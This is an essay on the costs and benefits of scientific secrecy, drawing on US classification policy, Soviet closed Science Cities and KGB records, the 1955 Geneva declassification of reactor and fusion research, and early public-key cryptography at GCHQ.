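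The task force was especially critical of special access programs, which admit only a short list of people with clearances. It argued that such limits could work in the Second World War because most of the best scientists were already doing secret research full time, and a closed project could still draw on many kinds of expertise. By 1970 most of the best scientists worked outside secret research. By this reasoning, how much secrecy harms research depends heavily on how much of a field's talent is doing secret work.

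### Universities and foreign rivals

In the early 1980s the debate moved to unclassified research at universities, which some officials thought the Soviet Union was exploiting. Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA, told scientists in January 1982 that they should consider possible harm to the nation before starting a project and before publishing the results. That August, pressure from the Defense Department led researchers to withdraw more than 100 unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego.

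In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The report found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through open scientific communication. Most had come through purchases, spying and other channels. The panel argued that the United States would gain more security from staying ahead than from secrecy, and that most university research should be free of restrictions.

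The Corson panel allowed for a small gray area of research that might need limits short of classification. Research had to meet four conditions to fall in this area: the field was moving quickly from science to application; the work had direct military uses or involved production techniques; the Soviet Union stood to gain a significant military benefit soon; and the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls. The conditions are strict because a restriction fails if the rival can get the same result elsewhere.

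Under NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan issued in September 1985, fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. This category covered basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security required control, the government should classify the work. Universities therefore did not have to guess which unclassified results might get them into trouble, though Congress could still restrict research by law.

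Those who thought this approach too relaxed had a reasonable argument. A rival that knows which early research looks promising can prepare for the weapon that may result, or start developing its own. The Pentagon had raised this concern when it asked for the 1970 review. A secret that lasts only a year may also be worth keeping if the competition is close. And scientists, who dominated these panels, bear much of the harm from secrecy themselves, while a leak harms everyone. The panels had better evidence about how technology had reached the Soviet Union than about how much research had been prevented by secrecy, so they could not show that they had struck the right balance.

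The same disagreement returned after the Cold War. In *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath*, Hoke reports that scientists and policy analysts complained that keeping classification at its peak level was doing more harm than good. In the 1990s Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a large amount of nuclear information. The Belfer Center's *Energy's Secrets* reports that security officials feared the release would help countries build nuclear weapons. After reports of leaks and possible theft, Congress and the administration froze automatic declassification, expanded the use of lie detectors and restricted international cooperation at the Energy Department's laboratories.

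Participants in a Belfer Center workshop worried that the tighter rules were hurting morale and making it harder to recruit and keep top scientists. Later reports found that limits on foreign visitors were constraining research. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science and Security at Risk* notes that the measures also covered laboratories that did no classified work, and that the energy secretary set up a commission in October 2000 to review them. Trying to protect nearly everything may not have improved security. In June 2000, Los Alamos disclosed that it had temporarily lost two hard drives containing sensitive information about weapon designs.

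More recent US rules mostly concern foreign influence, particularly from China. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum issued in January 2021, requires scientists who apply for federal money to disclose their foreign jobs and funding. It also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run security programs. The White House issued guidelines for these programs in July 2024. These rules leave scientists free to publish. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health also barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from its controlled-access databases, which hold information such as patients' genomes.

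Rules about who may take part in research can harm research even if every result is eventually published. A laboratory may lose a foreign collaborator, or a student may choose to study in another country, and a study that counts citations to secret and open inventions would not measure either loss.

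## Soviet closed cities and secret institutes

Secrecy reached nearly all of Soviet research, whereas in the United States it covered part of a mostly open system. The Soviet state owned almost every laboratory, factory and printing press, and about two-thirds of its research and development spending was military, according to *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2020). Because the state both kept the secrets and was the main customer for the research, it bore much of the harm that secrecy did to Soviet science.

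### Cities missing from the map

From the mid-1930s, but mostly after the Second World War, the Soviet government created or developed 95 middle-sized research towns in what is now Russia. Schweiger and colleagues call them Science Cities. The government built about a third of them from scratch. It moved scientists and engineers there from the rest of the country and offered them better apartments, shops and cultural life than elsewhere.

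Towns where people worked on nuclear weapons, missiles, aircraft or electronics were often closed. Visitors needed a permit and had to pass checkpoints, and foreigners could not enter. Anyone who wanted to move to a closed city needed clearance from the KGB, the security police. Residents had to keep secret where they lived. Some of these places appeared only on classified maps and went by the name of a larger city and a number, such as Tomsk-7. Secret institutes also had numbers, usually that of their post-office box.

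The Soviet government had to choose between hiding a town well and keeping it easy to use and supervise. It put some towns deep in the forests, far from highways and industry, and others close to Moscow. It built Snezhinsk, in the Urals, as a double of the nuclear weapons town of Sarov. Work could then continue if an enemy destroyed one of them, and the two could compete. Secret laboratories have no outside rivals to test their ideas, but by funding a second laboratory, the state gave Sarov's a rival within the secret system.

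Every Soviet organization had a "first department", supervised by the KGB, that kept its secret papers. Staff had to return these papers to the department's safes at the end of the day. Censors checked almost everything before it went to press, and scientists with high clearances could rarely travel abroad. The government made some exceptions, such as the reactor and fusion papers it released in the 1950s. But secrecy could deny a scientist credit even for a famous success. The government hid the identity of Sergei Korolev, who led its rocket program, until his death in 1966.

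### Rockets and computers

This system had some major successes. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Two months later it used the same type of rocket to launch the first artificial satellite, and in 1961 it put the first person in space.

Computing went much worse. Soviet engineers had a working electronic computer by 1951, but different organizations developed machines that could not run one another's programs. In the late 1960s the government decided to base its main series of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Copying a design that was already several years old made it hard to catch up.

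Secrecy may have harmed Soviet computing more than Soviet rocketry. A rocket program can succeed with one customer and a few design bureaus, while computers improve partly because many people use them, write programs for them and report problems. But the Soviet Union also had no computer companies competing for customers, which could have held the field back even without secrecy.

Harrison recounts in *Secret Leviathan* (2023) how the engineer Vladimir Fridkin designed a photocopier at the Institute of Crystallography in the early 1950s. Colleagues used it to copy articles from foreign journals without going through official channels. When the KGB found out, it had the machine dismantled and stopped its development. The state wanted to control printed matter, but it also cut its scientists off from research published openly abroad.

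### What became of the Science Cities

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, direct government spending on research fell by about 75% as a share of the economy, and about half of Russia's researchers lost their jobs. Schweiger and colleagues used this break to test whether the Science Cities had a lasting effect.

Science Cities tended to be in more densely populated areas and closer to railways than other Russian towns, so the researchers could not simply compare the two groups. Instead, they matched each Science City with a municipality that had a similar location and climate, similar populations in 1897, 1926, 1939 and 1959, and similar numbers of universities and military plants. Each pair had to match exactly on four traits, including whether the town was closed and whether it had research institutes in 1947. They found matches for 79 municipalities with Science Cities.

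The method assumes that the government's choice between two similar towns had nothing to do with their economic prospects. This is plausible because a few officials made the choice in secret with little expert advice. The economic historian Mark Harrison told the team that he imagined the officials choosing blindly.

The table shows how far ahead Science Cities were around 2010. The last column leaves out 14 towns that the Russian government resumed funding in the 2000s. When a patent application had several inventors, the team split the credit equally among them.

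| Science Cities' lead | Over all other municipalities | Over matched towns | Over matched towns, without the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with a university degree | 11.3 points | 4.5 points | 3.9 points |
| Jobs in research, computing and communications | 2.8 points | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Monthly pay in those jobs | 8,500 roubles | 4,400 roubles | 3,200 roubles |
| European patent applications, 2006–2015 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 3.4 |

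Matching removes more than half of the gap in education but hardly changes the gap in patents. Leaving out the 14 towns that received new funding cuts the patent gap by about 60%. The funding may have produced the extra patents, or the government may have chosen to fund the towns that were already doing best.

Small and medium-sized businesses in Science Cities had about twice the output per worker of those in other Russian municipalities, but only about 14% more than those in the matched towns. Among manufacturers there was no significant difference. The 2022 journal version also concluded that Science Cities remain more innovative and productive, with more highly skilled and better-paid workers.

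Aging Soviet scientists do not fully explain the advantage. Residents born after 1965 were also more likely to have degrees than people of the same age in the matched towns, though the gap was about 60% as large as among older residents. Local governments in Science Cities did not spend more per resident, either. Schweiger and colleagues think skilled people stayed and made one another more productive. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, they tentatively estimate that a government would have to offer highly skilled workers a subsidy of about 150% of the local wage to get a similar concentration of them.

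These lasting benefits do not show that secrecy was harmless. Schweiger and colleagues matched closed research towns with other closed towns, such as those with military bases, so any harm that closure did to both would cancel out. Five closed Science Cities had no suitable match, and official figures on wages and businesses are missing for all closed cities. The results also date from after the Cold War, when many residents could publish, change jobs or start companies. A town could have done well in 2010 because it had many scientists, even if secrecy had made them much less productive in 1970.

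The study also does not measure what other places lost. If the government moved a physicist from Leningrad to a Science City, the study counts the Science City's gain but not Leningrad's loss, because it excludes the country's two largest cities.

The team came closer to testing the effect of secrecy when they compared Science Cities that had worked on aviation, rockets or nuclear science, the most secret fields, with the rest. The two groups did not clearly differ in how far they were ahead of their matched towns in patents or population. But the most secret cities may have had more money, which could have made up for any damage from secrecy.

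### The cost of keeping track of secrets

Harrison has tried to measure the direct burden of secrecy on the Soviet state. *Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison, 2013) describes how officials tracked every classified document from the typist to the archive or the furnace. The sender and the recipient each recorded it in a ledger. Important offices checked their secret papers every month, and at least two people had to sign the inventory. Officials who burned a document had to certify its destruction.

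These records were also secret, so officials had to track them too. Suppose every two pages of secret material required one page of records. A hundred pages would need 50 pages of records, which would need another 25, and so on, for a total of 100 pages of records. When one KGB office in Lithuania changed hands in 1965, its list of papers included about 1,400 pages of documents in files and 2,600 pages of ledgers for tracking correspondence.

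To estimate the overall burden of secrecy, Harrison sorted the management files of the Lithuanian KGB by keywords in their catalog descriptions. Of the 1,003 files from 1954 to 1982, 34% were about tracking secret papers. Ordinary police work, the next largest category, accounted for 20%. For comparison, Harrison calculated that in 2010 the US departments of Defense, State and Justice spent 3.1% as much on protecting classified information as on the activities concerned.

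The gap is so large that Soviet secrecy was probably more expensive, but one percentage is a share of files and the other is a share of spending, decades later and in another country. The amount of paperwork also may not reflect the effort behind it, since a clerk might fill in a ledger in a few minutes while an investigator could spend months on a thin report. In *Costing secrecy*, Harrison (2015) calls it completely speculative to assume that all activities produced the same amount of paperwork for the effort involved.

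The surviving files may also be unrepresentative. Officials seem to have burned most of their ledgers, which would make the 34% figure too low. In the files from 1983 to 1991, the share rises to 71%, mainly because hundreds of ledgers from 1984 and 1985 happened to survive.

Lithuania was also a small border republic. Harrison argues that this matters little, because the KGB used the same methods throughout the country. A bigger problem is that the archive belonged to the security police, who may have been more secretive than other organizations. Even a perfect figure for the KGB would be weak evidence about laboratories, where much of the work consists of experiments and calculations rather than correspondence. The 34% figure is evidence that secrecy could take up much of an organization's time, but not that it took up a third of Soviet scientists' time.

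### Fear and delay

In 1947 Stalin introduced long prison sentences for disclosing state secrets by accident or through neglect. He was targeting officials and researchers he thought were too willing to share information and scientific findings with the Soviet Union's wartime allies. The rules for handling secret papers were themselves top secret, so officials with a lower clearance could go to prison for breaking rules they were not allowed to read.

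Harrison traced the effects through labor camp records. A camp's existence and location were secret, but its commander had to reveal them to order food, receive deliveries or draw money from the bank. Frightened commanders wrote to their superiors for help, and the superiors set up working groups. Over the following years officials proposed many solutions, but nobody would take responsibility for approving one. Work slowed for a while but did not stop, because people found ways around the rules and eventually became less afraid.

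Secret research institutes also had to order equipment and pay suppliers, so they may have had similar trouble. Harrison's records do not show how often this happened or how much research it delayed.

### Officials who could not find out

Compartmentalization also kept information from people in the government who needed it. In 1948 the finance ministry was preparing the national budget and asked the interior ministry to confirm how many prisoners and guards the camps had. The interior ministry refused because too many finance officials would have seen the figures.

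People also used secrecy to protect themselves. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison, 2017) describes how weapons designers in the 1930s hid projects from potential buyers as well as competitors. Defense manufacturers withheld their production costs from the defense ministry, although the law tied their prices to those costs. The state owned the designs and the factories, but this secrecy kept some of its officials from finding out what it had or what it was paying.

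Even the country's leaders lacked basic facts. In the 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted to decide how much to spend on defense. A military source said that four people knew the current figure, but Harrison concludes that the state had hidden military spending so well that nobody knew it. In a review of *Secret Leviathan*, Åslund (2023) adds that Gorbachev complained as president that he had not been allowed to see the real economic figures when he was second in the party.

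Secrecy also affected who got important jobs. In 1972 the KGB in the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys listed 79 people who held senior positions despite evidence against them. Of the 128 pieces of evidence, only three concerned recent behavior. Most of the rest concerned matters such as wartime actions, circumstances of birth, or relatives who had fled abroad. In *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy*, Harrison and Zaksauskiene suggest that such screening may have excluded talented people. But they argue that the Soviet economy was designed to limit the damage by relying on mass production, which needed few exceptional people. That is less reassuring for research, where a few exceptional people can matter a great deal.

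The screening was not always strict. The KGB refused about 7% of clearance applications in Lithuania, and managers often kept people it had rejected. Harrison roughly estimates that 0.8% of Lithuania's population had a clearance in 1979, compared with 1.5% of Americans in 2011.

### Fomin's defense of Soviet secrecy

Harrison believes Soviet secrecy mainly served to keep the Communist Party in power. He accepts that a little secrecy can make a state more effective, but thinks the Soviet Union went far beyond that point. Åslund doubts that even a little secrecy helps, because the Nordic countries have been unusually open since the 18th century and have very capable governments.

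The Russian economist Dmitry Fomin (2024) criticizes Harrison in *Миф о Левиафане* ("The Myth of Leviathan"), arguing that the threat of war explains Soviet secrecy better than the party's wish to stay in power. The government published many statistics in the 1920s, when memories of the party's underground years were still fresh. It became much more secretive in the 1930s as it prepared for war. It resumed publishing its statistical yearbook in 1957, once it had nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them. Britain and Germany also hid economic statistics during the Second World War. In Fomin's view, the Soviet Union differed in how long it remained on a war footing.

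Fomin also thinks that secrecy worked. The first Soviet atomic test surprised Western analysts, and they weren't convinced that the Soviet Union had long-range missiles until it launched a satellite in 1957. But he describes how American intelligence obtained a fur hat worn at Tomsk-7 and worked out from the radioactive dust on it that the site was producing plutonium.

Fomin makes a reasonable case that the military threat mattered, and the timing supports it. The threat explains the concealment of the 1933 famine and the dismantling of Fridkin's photocopier less well. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Harrison says Soviet leaders did not distinguish between the country's survival and their own.

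Fomin mostly argues about why the state kept secrets and what it gained, so he does little to undermine Harrison's estimates of the costs. If the threat was serious, those costs may have been justified. His examples also concern surprise. Hiding the bomb and the missile gave Western governments less time to respond, which is different from slowing Western research.

### Science cut off from abroad

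Soviet secrecy came with limits on foreign contact, which could have harmed research even if no result had been secret. The First World War provides a better test of such isolation. The war, and the boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies that followed, interrupted contact between the two sides. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that after 1914 scientists cited less recent work from abroad and the titles of their papers became less similar to those of foreign papers.

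Iaria and colleagues then used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad with those who had relied on the best research from home. Both groups lived through the war, but the first lost access to more of the research it built on. They found that the first group then published fewer papers in top journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work. It also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. Productivity fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The most prolific scientists had the largest absolute declines.

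This is some of the strongest evidence that researchers work more slowly when they lose access to outside research. It applies to researchers who keep their own work secret only to the extent that secrecy cuts off that access.

In *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (2014), Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin used data on about 800,000 translations to study what happened when restrictions on foreign ideas ended. After communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, translations from Western languages into the languages of formerly communist countries increased fivefold and reached Western levels. Translations between those countries' languages fell by two-thirds. In the sciences, the gap with Western countries closed completely, so readers had evidently wanted more Western scientific books than communist governments had allowed. But translations measure only access to ideas, and many researchers could read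 foreign journals without them. The study does not show how much better access would have increased researchers' discoveries.

### Why the Soviet case is a weak test

Secrecy was only one of many things that could have held Soviet science back, so blaming it for everything that went wrong would greatly exaggerate the harm it did. Planners decided what laboratories should develop, and a factory with no competitors had little reason to adopt a better product. The state also imprisoned and killed scientists. Some engineers, including Korolev, worked for a time as prisoners in secret design bureaus.

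Spying gave Soviet researchers foreign results that secrecy would otherwise have made harder to get. The first Soviet atomic bomb followed an American design that spies had supplied. A state with good spies can reveal little of its own research and still learn a lot from its rivals, which makes secrecy look less harmful to research than it would be for a company that has to rely on publications and conversations.

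The successes in weapons and space also do not show that secrecy helped, because those fields had first claim on money, equipment and talent. That priority could have hidden the harm from secrecy, as in American military research. The Soviet record shows that a state can do excellent research in secret if it makes that research a high enough priority, but not how much faster or cheaper the work would have been in the open.

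A better test would compare secret and open Soviet institutes that worked in the same field with similar budgets and staff. It would measure what each institute produced, how often each repeated work done elsewhere, and whether their results reached other Soviet laboratories. Neither the data on Science Cities nor the KGB files allow that comparison.

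## Nuclear secrecy and the 1955 release of reactor research

Nuclear physics comes closer to providing the comparison that the Soviet record lacks, because several governments measured the same quantities in secret and then published many of their measurements at one conference, in Geneva in August 1955. By then, scientists and officials in the United States had been arguing for ten years about whether secrecy slowed nuclear research more in other countries or at home.

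### The Smyth Report and the 1946 act

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US War Department released a history of the atomic bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how Smyth's history balanced openness and secrecy. Smyth explained the physics and the organization of the project but left out much of what a bomb builder would need. For example, he did not mention that xenon had absorbed so many neutrons in the Hanford reactors that it nearly prevented them from making plutonium.

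In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalled in 1962 that the officials responsible for secrecy had also wanted an official account. Too many people knew about the project to keep all of it quiet, and a published report would limit what they could say. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, warned in the report's foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties. Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* (2021), as quoted by Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (2023), that drawing attention to basic physics and administrative decisions helped protect the engineering secrets, which officials valued most.

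The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "restricted data" as all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private inventor thought of it, until the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) released it. The act therefore made information about civilian power reactors secret, along with information about bombs. It also largely ended the exchange of information with Britain and Canada, which had worked on the wartime project.

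### Who would lose more

In November 1945 Groves asked a committee of project scientists, led by Richard Tolman, what to declassify. In its first report, quoted by Manley, the committee said there were probably good reasons to control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years later. It recommended releasing elementary reactor theory at once, withholding the nuclear properties of certain key isotopes until the international situation became clearer, and keeping weapon designs secret.

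Groves accepted the plan, but reviewers had declassified only about 500 documents by the end of 1946. Manley, one of the reviewers, describes a growing panic in which many people wanted complete secrecy for anything remotely connected with the atom. The government did not officially recognize any unclassified areas of atomic energy research until September 1948.

Some officials doubted that secrecy would gain much time. The US government's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) estimated that disclosing the information other countries needed to discuss the US plan for controlling the bomb might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build one in five years.

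Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, thought even small disclosures were dangerous. In 1947 the AEC considered sending foreign scientists radioisotopes, which are radioactive forms of elements that doctors and biologists use for treatment and research. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes how Strauss objected that radioisotopes would also help with metallurgy and petroleum chemistry, which contributed to a country's ability to wage war. After the program began, Strauss blocked a small shipment of radioactive phosphorus to Helsinki because the Soviet Union might obtain it.

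The other four commissioners favored sharing isotopes because they expected the United States, which had the best technology, to benefit from the recipients' published findings faster than anyone else. They were relying on what economists later called absorptive capacity, the ability to make use of outside research. Recipients had to report on their work every six months, publish it if possible and admit visiting scientists of any nationality. Withholding isotopes also became less useful once others could supply them, and by 1951 Britain and Canada were doing so on much easier terms.

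The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It soon built a hydrogen bomb too, although the United States had never officially released information about that weapon. Smyth thought that continued secrecy could have delayed other countries by a few months or perhaps a year or two, and that by 1962 such a delay no longer seemed very important. That judgment was easier to make in 1962 than in 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and each year of delay would prolong its monopoly. Spies also helped the Soviet Union, so its quick success is not a fair measure of how long the secrets would otherwise have lasted.

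Edward Teller, who worked on the hydrogen bomb, became one of the best-known opponents of secrecy. In *Kicking the Secrecy Habit*, he argued that isolated laboratories must struggle for breakthroughs that others may already have made. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Teller Asks Release of Secrets*, he wanted in 1963 to make the government justify classifying a project, rather than make scientists justify publishing it. But he also believed that the spy Klaus Fuchs had advanced the Soviet bomb by ten years, a claim Krige calls a ludicrous exaggeration. That belief is hard to reconcile with his opposition to secrecy, since secrets that could save a rival ten years would have been well worth keeping.

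The critics explained clearly how secrecy slowed American research, but they had few measurements of the effect. In *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work for officials who classify nuclear information, Quist accepts that classification slows science but does not estimate by how much.

### What came out in 1955

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments share nuclear material and knowledge for peaceful uses, a program known as Atoms for Peace. Krige argues that the program was partly propaganda, meant to distract from a huge expansion of the American nuclear arsenal. It also suited an administration that wanted American companies to build and export reactors, which they could not easily do while the technology was secret.

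The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies develop nuclear power and made it easier to release information. By February 1956, officials had reviewed 25,000 technical reports. They fully declassified about a third and opened about a quarter to industry engineers who held a limited clearance. The rest apparently kept their existing classification.

The physicist Isidor Rabi, who organized the Geneva conference for the United States, found little enthusiasm for it at first. Rabi (1956), in *International Cooperation in Science*, recalls that scientists expected propaganda and thought secrecy would make the papers poor. According to the IAEA's *The Geneva Conference*, 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers and 1,428 people took part.

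The American delegation gave full engineering details of civilian reactors that were running or under construction, and brought a small working reactor. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that the United States declassified some information after the conference began, including how to extract uranium concentrates from ore. British scientists described an experimental reactor that produced as much fuel as it used. The Soviet delegation presented a 5,000-kilowatt power station and detailed measurements of nuclear fission.

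France forced one of the most sensitive disclosures. A wartime agreement barred the United States, Britain and Canada from releasing information without one another's consent, but France had never signed it. The chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had led plutonium work for a British and Canadian team during the war, persuaded the French government to publish a method of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. In War and Peace in the Nuclear Age's *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (1986), he said the American and British governments then decided to publish too. They had little to gain from keeping the method secret when France was about to publish it.

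Governments still kept bomb designs and uranium enrichment secret. The Soviet delegation said nothing about fast reactors, which can make more fuel than they burn, although it presented an active program at the next Geneva conference, in 1958. Whitman adds in *Assessment of the First Conference* that delegations held back engineering know-how from potential competitors, so business secrecy had replaced some of the government secrecy.

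### Comparing the measurements

Much of the excitement at Geneva was about nuclear cross-sections. A cross-section measures how likely a neutron is to react with a nucleus, expressed as the apparent target area of the nucleus in barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters). Reactor designers need cross-sections to work out how many neutrons will split the fuel and how many the coolant and other materials will absorb. Cross-sections are hard to measure, and there are thousands of them because they vary with the element and the speed of the neutron.

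The United States, Britain and Canada had released a few of these figures, for small research reactors, in late 1950. In 1955 governments declassified nearly all of them. A correspondent quoted in *Success of Geneva Atom Talks* said the Soviet figures agreed with the American and British ones wherever they could be compared. Press' *Atom Curtain Down* (1955) reported that the Soviet data mostly complemented Western measurements, which suggests that the programs had not simply repeated one another's work.

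Neither newspaper report gave the size of the remaining differences. The size matters because a small error can determine whether a reactor design works. Okrent's *Reactor Physics* describes two new values, presented at the 1958 conference, for how readily uranium-235 reacts with slow neutrons. They were 605 and 569 barns, each with a claimed error of 6 barns. Nobody could explain the difference of about 6%. The physicist Alvin Weinberg said of a similar dispute over uranium-233 that the uncertainty was about large enough to determine whether one branch of atomic energy had a future.

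Repeating a measurement is therefore not always a waste. Suppose three countries each measure the same 1,000 cross-sections, at a month per measurement, for a total of 3,000 months. If they cooperated, they might still want two independent measurements of each, which would take 2,000 months. Secrecy would then waste a third of the work, rather than the two-thirds it would waste if one measurement were enough. But it would also prevent the countries from comparing their results, which is the main reason to measure something twice.

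Releasing reactor data could help a country find possible errors in its own results, as a disagreement over heavy-water reactors shows. In 1955 American and Canadian measurements differed on buckling, a quantity that determines how large a reactor must be to sustain a chain reaction. Laboratories then exchanged fuel rods and repeated one another's measurements. French results agreed well with Canadian ones, and when Canadian scientists remeasured the American cases, the values shifted in the expected direction. By 1958 it appeared that the American results might contain a systematic error. The United States and Canada were close allies and might have found the problem privately, but the French results made it easier to tell which side was wrong.

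Other countries probably saved more work than the United States did, since they had less data to begin with. According to Time's *The Philosophers' Stone*, a Soviet delegate said the American cross-sections would help the Soviet Union's peaceful nuclear research enormously. American scientists also used what they heard. *Heavy element cross sections presented at Geneva, August 1955* (Hughes and Harvey, 1955) added new figures to the main American compilation. The United States, Britain and Canada also set up a joint committee on cross-sections.

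The American government also learned about Soviet science. The Atomic Energy Commission (1955) wrote on August 26 that its delegates had collected a large amount of information that should be valuable to the intelligence agencies. Krige reports that Soviet scientists were better than the Americans had expected. Frederick Seitz, who later led the Pentagon's 1970 review of secrecy, was alarmed by a huge Soviet particle accelerator and called for more American spending on high-energy physics. Openness may therefore have helped American physics partly by making its funders afraid of Soviet progress.

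### Fusion

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also ran separate programs on controlled fusion, which would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei. They kept this research secret partly because a fusion reactor would release neutrons that could be used to make bomb material. Researchers in all three countries tried to hold extremely hot gas in place with magnetic fields and found that the gas quickly became unstable and escaped.

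In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov described some of this work in a lecture at Harwell, Britain's main nuclear laboratory. Soviet experiments had produced neutrons, which looked like a sign of success, but they came from a small number of accelerated nuclei rather than from gas that was hot enough throughout. Harwell made a similar mistake despite Kurchatov's disclosure. In January 1958 it announced that neutrons from its own machine, ZETA, probably came from hot gas. It withdrew the claim a few months later, after one of its physicists, Basil Rose, had measured the neutrons' energies in different directions.

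The American and British governments declassified nearly all their fusion research in time for the 1958 Geneva conference, where fusion caused most of the excitement, according to Time's *Monster Conference*. Scientists could see how much the American, British and Soviet programs had overlapped and start to check one another's results.

The most important check came in 1969, when a British team confirmed a Soviet fusion result. The year before, Soviet scientists had reported that a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine, had heated gas to about ten million degrees and held it for much longer than other designs could. Many Western scientists doubted this because the Soviets had measured the temperature indirectly. Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet program, invited a team from Britain's Culham laboratory to Moscow to measure it with a laser, a method in which the British were ahead. Princeton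 had converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak by 1970, and other laboratories soon built their own.

Publication alone had not persuaded other scientists, so much of the benefit came from letting foreigners bring their equipment into the laboratory. The Soviet team gained recognition and a reliable measurement but lost its lead. By the mid-1980s the largest tokamaks were in the United States, Western Europe and Japan. Secrecy would probably have slowed fusion research as a whole, but it might have kept the Soviet Union ahead for longer.

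Governments released the fusion research once its military uses seemed remote. The success of that release is therefore weak evidence for releasing research that a rival could soon turn into a weapon.

### What the release can prove

The 1970 Pentagon review cited the declassification of reactor research as an example of the benefits of openness, but no study seems to have measured how the declassification affected publications, patents or reactor building. Simple counts suggest an effect. In 1955 only Canada and the United States presented papers on natural-uranium reactors that use heavy water, while six countries took part in a panel on them in 1958. The total number of papers doubled to 2,135 between those years.

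These increases could have happened for other reasons. By 1961, the United States had signed 39 agreements to help countries with research reactors, and these typically provided fuel as well as information. The 1954 act changed who could develop nuclear power and also made information easier to release. American companies had been reluctant to invest partly because they expected to lose money, and declassification did not make reactors cheap. Whitman later admitted that enthusiasts in 1955 had overestimated how soon nuclear power would be economical.

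Conference papers are also a poor measure of progress. Okrent noticed that the 1958 conference had fewer contributions on nuclear data because scientists had been exchanging these data freely since 1955. A successful release could therefore make later conferences less exciting.

The 25,000 reports that officials reviewed might allow a better test. A researcher could compare work on the subjects of the declassified reports with work on the subjects of those that stayed secret, before and after the review. Officials presumably released the less sensitive reports first, so the two groups would differ, but a difference-in-differences analysis could correct for some of that difference. Checking whether American laboratories later cited foreign work that built on the released reports would also help show what the United States gained in return.

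### Reactors and the spread of weapons

The strongest objection to the release is that it helped more countries build nuclear weapons. Rabi warned in 1956 that every nuclear power plant produces material that can be used in a bomb, and that other countries would gradually rediscover how to make a bomb. The plutonium extraction method that France published was still used around the world in 1986. Goldschmidt thought that without the French paper the method would have stayed secret for a long time, which might have slowed the spread of weapons. He said hardly anyone worried about this in 1955.

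Canada gave India a research reactor, and France secretly agreed to build a similar one for Israel. Neither reactor was subject to international inspections. India used plutonium from the Canadian reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. The reactors probably mattered more than the conference papers, because a country that knows how to extract plutonium still needs a source of it. But the published extraction methods made the reactors more useful to a government that wanted a bomb.

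The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons in 1955, so the release could do less to change its contest with the United States, which had worried American officials most. The greater danger came from countries without the bomb, which had not been the main target of the secrecy.

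## Cryptography developed in secret and in the open

The physicists at Geneva could check their secret measurements against one another, but nobody had been trying to make those measurements fail. A cipher, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can recover it, has to withstand people who want to break it. Cryptography is therefore a good field for studying one harm of secrecy, that insiders miss errors outsiders would have found. Insiders in cryptography have also sometimes been years ahead of outsiders.

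### Secret keys and secret designs

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, listed the requirements for a good military cipher. One of them, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a piece of information, today usually a long random number, that users choose and can change. The cipher's design is the method that uses the key to scramble messages.

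Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, counts the method, the construction of a machine and the key setting as forms that the shared secret can take. Losing a secret design can do more harm than losing a key. Users whose key is stolen lose the messages they sent with it and pick another, but if a thief learns a secret design on which the security of a million phones depends, the owner may have to replace them all. A design is also harder to keep secret, because engineers and factories need it and anyone who buys the device can take it apart.

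A government can follow Kerckhoffs's principle by building a cipher that would stay secure if published, and still keep the design secret as an extra obstacle. The case for publishing depends on the further claim that friendly outsiders will find the weaknesses before an enemy does.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys was expensive for armed forces. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem. The recipient gives everyone a key that encrypts messages and keeps secret the only key that decrypts them. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, worked this out before academics did. The dates come from Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*.

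| | GCHQ (secret) | Academics (public) |
|---|---|---|
| General idea | James Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 |
| Method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 |
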